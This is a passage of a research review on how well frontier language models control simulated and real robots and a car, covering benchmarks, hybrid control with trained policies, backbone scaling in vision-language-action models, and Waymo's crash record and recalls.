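*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested twelve models on simulated pendulums, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The models gave commands at several levels. At the lowest, they set joint forces or gripper movements one step at a time. They could also write a Python program to control the robot, train a controller by reinforcement learning, or steer an existing controller.

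The models performed poorly at the lowest level of control and on the most complicated bodies. With direct control of the arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, but none got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one. The team therefore paused the simulation while each model computed its answer, so slowness did not cause these failures.

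Longer reasoning, which has helped a lot in mathematics, made little difference to most of the scores. A pointing tool helped far more, raising Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks from 6% to 32%. The tool let the model mark a spot in the camera image and find out which object was there and how far away it was. The model seems to have had more trouble locating objects than working out what to do with them.

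All the models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). But on 40 tasks familiar to MolmoAct, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the models supervising it. Mythos Preview in particular often replaced movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of the attempts.

A few trials with a real four-legged robot pointed to the same trouble with location. No model could steer it through one lap of the office corridors using only the camera. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward the reflection of its target, a table, in a glass door until someone stopped it.

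### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

In September, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5% over 2,100 attempts. The best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, averaged 19.3%, and π0.5 averaged 6.9%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.9% with the same cameras, commands and software as GPT-6 Astra.

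The jump from 0.9% to 22.5% is some of the best evidence for the single-trajectory view, because only the model changed. The result doesn't show which part of OpenAI's training caused the jump. The lead over DM0.5 is weaker evidence, because the language models also had a written guide to each task and its scoring stages, and the trained policies did not.

GPT-6 Astra's success rate also varied widely by type of task. It did better than DM0.5 on tasks with open-ended instructions (31% versus 2%) but worse on tasks that demand precision (4% versus 17%). In a mahjong task, GPT-6 Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's, but it failed all 50 attempts to complete the task. The best of the trained policies succeeded 90% of the time.

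Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, measured one likely cause of failure. In three example tasks, GPT-6 Astra's estimates of the distance to an object were wrong by an average of 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres. An error that large may not matter when picking up a mug, but it would make a plug miss its socket. Giving the model a map of the true distances raised its success on four difficult tasks from 47.5% to 67.5%, so about a third of attempts still failed. Each condition had 40 attempts, so chance could account for some of the gain.

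### When a trained policy helps

The robotics company Galbot compared direct control, hybrid control and π0.5 alone across several kinds of work. The table shows the results, from *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). Each row covers 50 attempts per method, except the household rows, which cover 25.

| Tasks | In π0.5's training? | π0.5 alone | Direct | Hybrid |
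|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: one arm, mostly picking and placing | No | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboDojo: two arms, ten tasks | Yes | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Robot hands with fingers (score out of 100) | Yes | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |
| Household: single tasks | Yes | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Household: familiar combinations of tasks | Yes | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Household: new combinations of tasks | No | 4% | 56% | 36% |

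(The 16% for π0.5 on RoboDojo comes from published results, which Galbot reweighted to match its ten tasks.)

Hybrid control beat direct control on tasks π0.5 had trained on, and direct control did better on the others, though some of the gaps are small, such as 49 successes against 46 on RoboLab. A simple explanation is that a trained policy helps when it can already roughly make the movement. Otherwise, the general-purpose model has to keep correcting unsuitable proposals.

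In the hybrid RoboDojo attempts, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the steps the robot carried out. With the robot hands, it supplied 88%, and GPT-6 Astra's corrections made up the other 12% and raised the score from 44.2 to 61.6. GPT-6 Astra most often intervened after a missed grasp, a dropped object or a failed placement. This division of labour fits the layered view well. It also shows that a model can usefully supervise π0.5 without being trained to do so.

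GPT-6 Astra did much worse when its commands had to specify continuous, coordinated motion. In one test it had to keep a cylinder turning in a robot hand by commanding the finger joints. It kept the cylinder at the right angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a controller trained on that task. With a rectangular block, it never lost its grip in five runs, but it turned the block too slowly. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go while others hold on, and the model mostly kept its fingers where they were.

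Walking was harder still. For every half-second of motion, the model had to supply 1,625 numbers describing the body's posture and speed, which a trained controller tried to follow. The model attempted an obstacle course five times and never reached the end, stopping 6.5 metres short of the goal on its last attempt. A specialised motion generator using the same controller finished the course in 13 seconds.

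The same model navigated well when given simpler commands, which moved a simulated robot forward by 25 centimetres or turned it by 30 degrees. It followed written directions to the goal in 46 of 50 tests, compared with 36 for the best specialised navigation models, so difficulty choosing where to go does not explain its failure to walk.

### Demonstrations and ten times the steps

In October, SenseNova's Joint Research Team tried to find the highest success rates GPT-6 Astra could reach on twelve benchmarks (*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, 2026). Where a benchmark came with demonstrations, the model studied them beforehand and wrote a package of notes, example movements, reference images and small programs, which it could consult during every attempt. Its parameters did not change. On most of the benchmarks, the team also allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps.

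With both changes, success on RoboDojo reached 81.9%. The team's other RoboDojo experiments, run under conditions closer to the usual ones, show how much the score depends on the set-up.

| Set-up on RoboDojo | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct control | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra reviewing π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with studied demonstrations | 29.7% |
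| GPT-6 Astra with studied demonstrations and π0.5 | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with studied demonstrations and up to ten times the steps | 81.9% |

Extra steps roughly tripled the success rate because the model could detect a failed grasp and try again. The published results for other systems used the standard number of steps, so 81.9% is not a fair comparison with DM0.5's 19.3%. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to specify joint angles instead of gripper positions lowered its success rate under direct control from 15.6% to 9.7%.

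Zhang and colleagues found that demonstrations lowered GPT-6 Astra's success rate across 340 matched attempts on 34 tasks. They gave the model one example of each task, recorded with the objects in a different layout. The example was either a set of images with gripper positions or a written account of the same movement.

The two findings are compatible if the form of a demonstration matters, as Zhou and colleagues found. On five tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 64% of the time without a demonstration. It succeeded 46% of the time when shown only the first and last frames of a successful attempt, 64% with a longer series of frames, 78% with written steps, and 86% with a combination of frames, written steps and recorded movements. With 50 attempts per condition, the drop to 46% could be chance, but the rise to 86% probably isn't.

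A demonstration also has to resemble the new situation. SenseNova's team found that the packages helped less as the test tasks differed more from the recorded ones. A single recording with the objects in other positions may point the gripper toward the wrong place, while a whole training set, studied in advance, is more likely to include a similar case. On RoboLab, which has no training set, the team reported only moderate success, far below the 98% on the ten tasks that Galbot chose.

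He, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, also found that records of movements help more than descriptions. They had the model drive a simulated robot across a lobby to press a lift button, which took 1,025 seconds on average. A written summary of an earlier success reduced this to 878 seconds, and adding images, commands and joint positions recorded together reduced it to 321. Similarly, a written description of the robot's body did not make the model faster, but files with the exact geometry and camera positions cut the time by more than half.

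Learning from examples without retraining is a general ability of language models, so its extension to movement supports the single-trajectory view. But most of these examples were recordings of robots doing the same tasks, and someone had to collect them. GPT-6 Astra had its lowest success rate on the RoboDojo tasks with no demonstrations of their own, even with the extra steps.

### Contact and the sense of touch

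Tasks that depend on contact are the hardest for the model. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) built 16 household tasks twice, once with real objects and once in a matching simulation. GPT-6 Astra tried each version three times.

| What the task requires | Examples | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable grip and good alignment | Hanging up a hat, nesting cups | 80.0% | 66.7% |
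| Controlled force as well | Opening a drawer, wiping a whiteboard | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Controlled force while changing grip | Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0% | 0% |

The last row rests on 12 attempts in each setting, too few to rule out an occasional success, but the failures match the model's difficulty with turning a cylinder in the robot's fingers. The real and simulated results agree closely, which suggests that unrealistic physics in simulations isn't the only problem.

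In *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra stated the purpose of each robot movement across 12 benchmarks, and a second copy of the model judged whether the movement had achieved it. Failed grasps were the most common problem, though misalignment was the main problem where tolerances were tight. Only 0.2% of failed movements involved a different object, order or category from the one stated. This figure probably understates how often the model misunderstood the task, because if it named the wrong object and then picked it up, the movement would have achieved its stated purpose.

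In half of the successful attempts, the model corrected at least one failed movement. A pilot test in *VICTR* (2026) led to a similar conclusion. GPT-6 Astra always identified the right objects, but policies made for robots carried out the movements better.

Most of these tests gave the model no sense of touch, however, so its difficulty with contact is not an absolute limit. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) added sensors to the robot's fingertips and had the model summarise 40 expert demonstrations of each task. Its success rate averaged 93.8% on five simulated contact tasks, about the same as that of policies with extensive touch training. Without the touch data, its success rate at inserting an object into a hole fell from 99% to 31%. With touch, it could tell that the object was stuck and try a different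 angle.

Zhou and colleagues found that the model performed best when it received touch data as text. On five contact tasks, success was 14% with camera images alone, 30% when the researchers added pictures from the touch sensors, and 50% when they instead gave the forces as numbers. The model could apparently use a new sense once somebody translated its data into a familiar form. This result is consistent with both views, because a new component removed a bottleneck and the general-purpose model used it without any training.

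None of the five tasks in Wang's study required the robot to unscrew something or turn it over in its fingers, so touch may not solve those problems.

### The same strengths and weaknesses in other models

GPT-6 Astra is not the only general-purpose model that has controlled robots directly. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with the same control software on the RoboColiseum benchmark. Scores are out of 100 and include credit for partly finished tasks.

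| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 |

The four trained policies in the comparison scored between 63 and 66 on general manipulation, ahead of all four general-purpose models. Three of the general-purpose models beat every trained policy on instructions and spatial reasoning. All four general-purpose models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim.

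The models rank in the same order on spatial reasoning and manipulation, as they would if a general factor extended to physical skill. But four models are far too few to establish such a factor, and the researchers ran Gemini 4 Argon at a lower reasoning setting than the others. Both sets of tasks also used a robot, so being better at using the control software would have raised a model's scores on both.

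RoboColiseum shows that models from three companies have gained some ability to control robots. *VICTR* and the study by Du and colleagues came later but still used GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

### Minutes of computing for seconds of movement

Simulations usually pause while the model computes, which hides how slow direct control is. SenseNova's team calculated that the standard RoboDojo limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement per attempt. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 55 minutes to compute those movements. With the longer limit, an attempt took more than three hours. In the walking test, the last attempt needed 250 answers at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computing for 30 seconds of motion.

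Direct control is also expensive. SenseNova's team estimates that a million tokens cost about a dollar, because nearly all of them are earlier input, which is billed at a discount when the model rereads it. At that price, the Galbot Team's figures imply a cost of about $87 per successful RoboDojo attempt with direct control. The figure for hybrid control is about $26, because it used fewer tokens and succeeded more often.

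Most of the conditions behind the 81.9% are absent on real robots. SenseNova's team ran GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots without demonstrations, usually with a one-hour limit. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Taking more steps now had drawbacks too. Pressing too hard on the table triggered safety stops, and repeated grasping heated a robot hand to 62 °C, which interrupted the attempt. With the same kind of hand, the model failed all three grasps, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote grasping routines for it.

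The team also built a simulated flat in which time doesn't stop. GPT-6 Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. By the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred.

The model can get around the delay by writing a program to react in its place. GPT-6 Astra did this unprompted in the lift-button experiments, writing a routine that alternated short movements with checks of the camera image. He and colleagues turned the routine into reusable tools, which shortened the final approach to the button by about 30%. The model still chose the direction, but ordinary code handled the quick checks.

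### How far the physical skill comes from general training

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict layered view, in which a better model helps only where the old one was the bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra replaced the trained policy and still had the highest average on RoboDojo. It also completed 14 of 25 new combinations of household tasks, while π0.5 completed one. A model that lacks robot data can evidently still have useful physical skill, at least for picking things up and putting them down.

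The single-trajectory view needs more evidence than this, because no study here compared a model's improvement in mathematics or code with its improvement at controlling a robot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may each have trained their models on spatial or physical tasks, which would fit the contingent explanation. The experiment with two copies of a model, one with extra training in mathematics, would distinguish between these explanations, but nobody outside the companies can run it on their leading models.

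Future progress may also be faster on some parts of the problem than on others. General progress in AI is likely to produce faster and cheaper models, which would help with the egg task. Those models would not by themselves help with walking or turning a cylinder, because the simulations already gave GPT-6 Astra as much time as it needed for each command.

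## Whether a larger language model makes a better trained robot controller

Direct control by GPT-6 Astra is slow and expensive, so most robots will probably keep using trained policies for some time. General progress in AI could still improve those robots through their policies' pretrained backbones. If progress in language models and robots is coupled, replacing a policy's backbone with a stronger one should improve the robot without any new robot data. On the layered view, this should work only until something other than the backbone limits the robot's performance.

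### The argument that small backbones are good enough

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026) argued that robotics depends only weakly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A robot policy uses its backbone to interpret the command and recognise what the cameras show, and small open models already do this well enough. The backbone of π0 has 3 billion parameters, and that of Helix, a model from the humanoid company Figure, has 7 billion. Once a backbone can reliably find the cup on the table, better understanding of language or images won't necessarily improve the robot's movement toward it. This would explain why new frontier models usually make little difference to robotics.

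The essay also describes how frontier models might overtake the usual approach of collecting ever more robot data. In it, ameliakmichael suggests that these models could control robots themselves, most likely by making the high-level decisions and leaving the fast motion to a trained policy. Galbot's hybrid tests of GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 did roughly this a month later. Frontier models could also help researchers train better robot policies by building simulations with realistic friction, inferring robot movements from existing video, or inventing better training methods. Any of these could reduce the need for new recordings, so forecasts based on today's data-scaling curves might greatly underestimate the pace of progress.

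There are reasons to doubt this too. Coding agents have not yet sped up robotics dramatically, which ameliakmichael takes as possible evidence that collecting real-world data is unavoidable. The usual approach might also produce very capable robots before frontier models change anything.

The overtaking argument is hard to test because it depends on a threshold of ability that nobody has located. The weak-coupling argument is easier to test. If it is right, a robot's success should rise with the size of its backbone up to a modest level and then flatten.

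### Small gains beyond 4 billion parameters

In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. They trained each policy on several simulated benchmarks at once, using the same data and the same small action network, and trained the backbone as well.

| Success rate | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: one arm at a table | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
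| SimplerEnv: WidowX arm | 52.1% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0: two arms, varied scenes | 79.1% | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| RoboCasa-GR1: humanoid at a table | 50.7% | 57.3% | 58.2% |

LIBERO is too easy to show a difference between backbones with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the other benchmarks, going from 2 to 4 billion added between 7 and 18 percentage points, and going from 4 to 8 billion added about one. The humanoid policy still failed more than 40% of the time, so it had room to improve. On the humanoid benchmark, increasing the number of examples in each training step from 64 to 1,024 raised success from 40.0% to 59.2%, a larger effect than changing the backbone's size.

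In other studies, too, increasing the language model's size alone did little. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) enlarged only the language part of a policy. Success rose by less than two points between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and did not rise further at 7 billion. Enlarging the action network added 9.4 points. They caution that longer or more precise tasks might benefit from larger backbones. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine backbones, including Qwen3-VL at 2, 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The 2-billion version scored highest of the nine on two of the three benchmarks.

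The backbone still matters. When Ye and colleagues started from random parameters instead of a pretrained model, success on the humanoid benchmark fell from 57.3% to 28.8%. Training on images and text therefore transfers to robots, as the single-trajectory view predicts, but in these experiments a few billion parameters were enough for most of the benefit.

The flattening may also depend on how developers connect the backbone to the robot's movements. *LAP* (2026) describes policies built on Google's Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. When training expressed movements in language, prediction error kept falling as the backbone grew. In a copy of π0.5's design, the error stopped falling and then rose. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that vision-language backbones of 8 and 32 billion parameters still had trouble learning from varied robot data. With a video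 model as the backbone, success rose from 21% at 5 billion parameters to 50% at 14 billion. Larger models may therefore contain useful knowledge that the usual design fails to pass on to the robot controller.

### ScaleVLA and its 552-billion-parameter backbone

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared a far larger backbone, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with five backbones of 2 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL family and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 family. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a fraction of them for each token.

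Robot training updated only the action network, using flow matching, and left the parameters of every backbone frozen. Within each benchmark, the action network had the same design and starting parameters and learned from the same demonstrations for every backbone. The results therefore show how much useful information for control each backbone's vectors already contained.

| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa kitchens |
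|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% |

LIBERO-PRO tests policies on LIBERO tasks with changed objects or surroundings, without retraining them, so the largest backbone's 14-point lead there suggests that it copes better with unfamiliar conditions. It also needed fewer demonstrations, reaching 87.8% with ten per task on the LIBERO tasks that vary the goal, while the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 backbone reached 85.6% with fifty.

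On a real two-armed robot, each policy had to pick up a phone charger, pass it to the other hand and plug it in. With the charger near its usual starting position, the policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and the one with the 2-billion-parameter backbone in 4 of 10. All the failures happened while inserting the plug. This is some evidence against the weak-coupling argument, because if the backbone only interpreted commands and recognised objects, its size shouldn't have made much difference at that stage. One possible explanation is that the larger model's vectors contain more precise information about where the plug and socket are.

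The large backbone was also faster than expected for its size. In the kitchen tests, it took 216 milliseconds to produce a set of movements, compared with 115 for the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 backbone. It ran only the first half of its layers, once per set of movements, and generated no text. However, it needed four data-centre processors instead of one, so cost and hardware may be bigger obstacles than delay.

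### Other explanations for the gain

Size explains little of the variation among the five smaller backbones. Qwen3-VL did worse on LIBERO-PRO with 32 billion parameters than with 2 billion, and the kitchen results barely changed from 2 to 32 billion. Almost all the improvement on these two benchmarks came with the switch to DeepSeek's model, which also differs in family, architecture and training data. In the kitchen tests, it received 568 input tokens per observation while the others received 212, so it may have done better there because it had more detailed images. Yu and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

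How many demonstrations a larger backbone saves depends partly on when training stops. With five demonstrations per task, the largest backbone led the 2-billion-parameter one by 38 points after 5,000 training steps, on both the goal tasks and the long tasks. After 20,000 steps, its lead had shrunk to 10 points on the goal tasks and 21 on the long ones, so much of the apparent saving came from faster learning. With fifty demonstrations per task, the lead over the best smaller backbone disappeared on both sets. In the RoboCasa kitchens, however, it grew from 5 to 9 points when demonstrations increased from 30 to 100 per task, so more robot data doesn't always close the gap.

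Freezing may also disadvantage small backbones. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing just the vision encoder of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model halved its success rate on SimplerEnv, from 48% to 24%. Ye and colleagues' unfrozen 4-billion-parameter backbone averaged about 98% on LIBERO, slightly above the frozen 552-billion-parameter one. *ScaleVLA* is good evidence that DeepSeek's vectors are more useful than smaller models' when none are adapted, but weaker evidence that a developer who can retrain a small backbone should switch to a huge one.

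The charger result comes from very few trials. If the two policies were equally good, a gap as large as 9 against 4 would occur about 6% of the time. In layouts further from the training examples, the scores were closer (8 of 15 and 5 of 15). The two policies also had almost identical errors in predicting recorded movements (0.0094 and 0.0095). The real difference could be smaller than it was in the trials, or prediction error on recordings could be a poor guide to closed-loop performance, as it has been in driving.

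### What robot pretraining can replace

Yu and colleagues also tested the backbone of π0.5, which has about 3 billion parameters and had already been trained on a large amount of robot data. With the same new action network, it succeeded in 8 of 10 ordinary charger trials and 7 of 15 unfamiliar ones, one fewer than the largest backbone in each case. A small backbone trained on robot data may therefore be nearly as useful as one about 180 times its size that has not been.

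Robot pretraining can reduce the number of demonstrations needed by a similar amount. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compared π0 and π0.5, which share a backbone design but differ in how Physical Intelligence trained them. π0.5 matched π0 with between a fifth and a half as many demonstrations. On LIBERO's long tasks, π0.5 reached 63.5% with 25 demonstrations spread over ten tasks. The 552-billion backbone reached 62.2% with 50 demonstrations, or 71.8% after longer training. The comparison between π0.5 and the 552-billion backbone is rough, because Chand and Villa Floran retrained the whole π0.5 network and reported its best result during training.

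Supporters of the single-trajectory view can point out that a general-purpose model made up for much of the missing robot data. This would make k in the extended scaling formula greater than zero for general pretraining. But that pretraining included images as well as text, so the result doesn't give a value of k for mathematics and code. Supporters of the layered view can reply that robot data produced nearly the same improvement without a better general-purpose model.

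### Separating general ability from size

Larger models usually have more training and higher scores on most tests, so size and general ability are hard to tell apart. A simple model of robot performance would be:

robot success = a + b × log N + c × G

N is the number of parameters in the backbone, G is its general ability, measured for example by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a, b and c are constants. The single-trajectory view requires c to be clearly above zero. If N and G always rise together, b and c can't be estimated separately.

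Researchers could separate the effects of size and general ability by comparing four backbones from one family, an older and a newer model at each of two sizes. Suppose the newer 8-billion-parameter model matches the older 32-billion-parameter one on general tests. Robots built on those two should perform equally well if only ability matters, while robots built on the two 32-billion-parameter models should do so if only size matters. All four backbones would need the same image tokens, action network and robot data. Researchers should train each policy until it stops improving, with several runs for both frozen and unfrozen backbones. Reliably detecting a rise in success rate from 60% to 70% would take about 360 attempts per policy, compared with the 25 in the charger experiment.

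In a rough comparison from Zhang and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL beat the older Qwen2.5-VL at similar sizes by 8 to 12 points on SimplerEnv, but by only about one point on LIBERO's long tasks. Each SimplerEnv score is based on 96 attempts, so even a 12-point gap could be due to chance. Across all nine backbones, scores on general tests of answering questions about images correlated with robot success on one benchmark but not on the other two.

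Another approach is to keep the backbone's size fixed and teach it a new skill. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL extra training on questions about planning and reasoning, then built robot policies on it. With a simple action network, success rose by 2.8 points on LIBERO's long tasks but fell by 8 points on SimplerEnv and 2 on the humanoid benchmark. Better planning in words evidently doesn't always improve a trained controller. However, such narrow training can damage other abilities, so a broad improvement in the model might still help.

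None of these studies changed only a backbone's training in mathematics or code. An experiment could do this by giving one of two copies of a backbone extra training in mathematics, then training the same robot policy on each copy. Anyone with enough computing power could run it on Qwen3-VL, whose parameters are public.

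## Driving by general-purpose models and by specialised systems

Robot experiments usually cover hundreds or a few thousand attempts, mostly in simulation. By contrast, Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles without a human driver. General-purpose models have now driven a real car, but only in an empty car park.

### Four models in a Toyota Corolla

DrivingBench, the September 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra steered a Corolla round a course of traffic cones, also included three other models. The 127-metre course had one left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends, and ended in a parking area marked by blue cones. Ramabadran and colleagues fitted the car with a small computer running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. They used openpilot only to carry out steering and speed commands, so the model made all the decisions about where to go.

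Each model had three tools. One returned two camera images along with the car's speed and steering. Another set a direction, a steering percentage, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The third braked immediately. The car kept following a command while the model generated the next one, and a new command replaced the old one at once. If a command ran out before a new one arrived, the car braked. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake and stopped the car when it left the course or was about to hit something.

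The team originally asked the models for a path, in metres or as points in the camera image. The models weren't good enough at judging absolute distances, so the team switched to steering percentages, which a model could compare with the steering the car reported.

After a failed attempt, the model had to explain what went wrong and then tried again in the same conversation, up to three times in all.

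| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Median time to produce a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 seconds |

The percentages show how far along the course the car got while staying within four metres of the centre line. With a limit of three metres, GPT-6 Astra's first attempt would have scored 17%. On its second attempt, the model reached the finish area 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. A person would need well under a minute.

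### Why ten of the eleven attempts failed

Eight attempts ended at the first turn, where the models detected a diagonal line of cones but placed the lane on the wrong side of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, treated a cone's colour as a sign of which side of the lane it marked.

Outdated images also caused trouble. When the car accepted a command from GPT-6 Astra, it had typically moved about four metres since the camera took the last image the model had seen. At a city speed of 50 km/h, the car would travel 68 metres in the 4.9 seconds the model typically needed. Claude Fable 5.1 mostly avoided this problem by letting each command run out, so the car stood still while the model computed. But the steering wheel turned only when the car was rolling, and changing the steering took about twice as long from a standstill.

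The two attempts that failed further along the course failed because of planning. GPT-6 Astra sped up on a straight and left too little room for the next right turn. Claude Fable 5.1 entered the same turn with only 30% steering, using an image that was 20 seconds old.

The set-up made the task harder. The prompt gave the time for a 90-degree turn at full steering and 1 metre per second as about 60 seconds, but it actually took about 25. The car could also overshoot the set speed, and once reached 2.8 metres per second when GPT-5.6 Sol had set the speed to 1.

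The models' explanations of their failures were mostly accurate, but two of the four models didn't drive any better afterwards. Grok 4.6 concluded that it should send each new command before the old one ran out. On its next attempt, every command after the first arrived after the car had stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that it should ignore the cones' colours and keep the line on its left, then sent two commands to go straight ahead and ended up in the same place as before.

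GPT-6 Astra did change its driving after concluding that it should go more slowly near bends. On its second attempt, it never commanded a speed above 0.8 metres per second and checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13. Claude Fable 5.1 improved because it finally kept the diagonal line on the correct side. As the layered view would predict, accurate reasoning about an error therefore does not always accompany better control of the car, but the two were more closely linked in the strongest model.

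These results come from one trial per model, and the attempts within a trial weren't independent because they shared a conversation. At 95% confidence, one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and one failure with a rate as high as 95%. Each model also ran in its own company's agent software or a third party's, so the results don't separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

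### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The service had grown to 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). California alone had about 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides that month, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

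The company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's crash data comes from the reports that US law requires it to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and includes crashes regardless of fault. The human crash rates come from police reports and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by district. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police, but does not make this adjustment for serious injuries.

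Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver's car adds only one to Waymo's. Counting each collision between human drivers once would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

The 95% figure implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% when accounting only for chance, which is still large. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people over about 50 million miles.

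The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones. The human rates also leave out freeways. People off-site can help Waymo's cars, and a crash rate doesn't show how often the cars need that help.

### Closed lanes, police officers and school buses

In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called an "imminent hazard to public safety". Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one car also drove onto the shoulder to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

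Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. The recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. At September's pace, passengers in California would have taken about two million rides over the same period. The incidents were therefore very rare per ride, although only some rides use freeways, but they were frequent enough for a regulator to intervene. Waymo had no permanent remedy by the end of November, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

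A second recall concerned police officers directing traffic. A Waymo car had followed an officer's instructions, then was in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), which also mentions federal investigations into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

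Errors around school buses have proved harder to fix. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights, and the company finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after that date. NHTSA's current inquiry into whether the correction worked covers 2,895 vehicles.

Most miles contain no school bus, closed lane or police officer directing traffic, so a car can handle those situations badly and still have a far better overall crash record than people do.

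### From one success to a reliable service

A first success shows that a system can do a task under some conditions. Reliability depends on how often the system fails across all the conditions it will meet, and that failure rate can stay high long after the first success.

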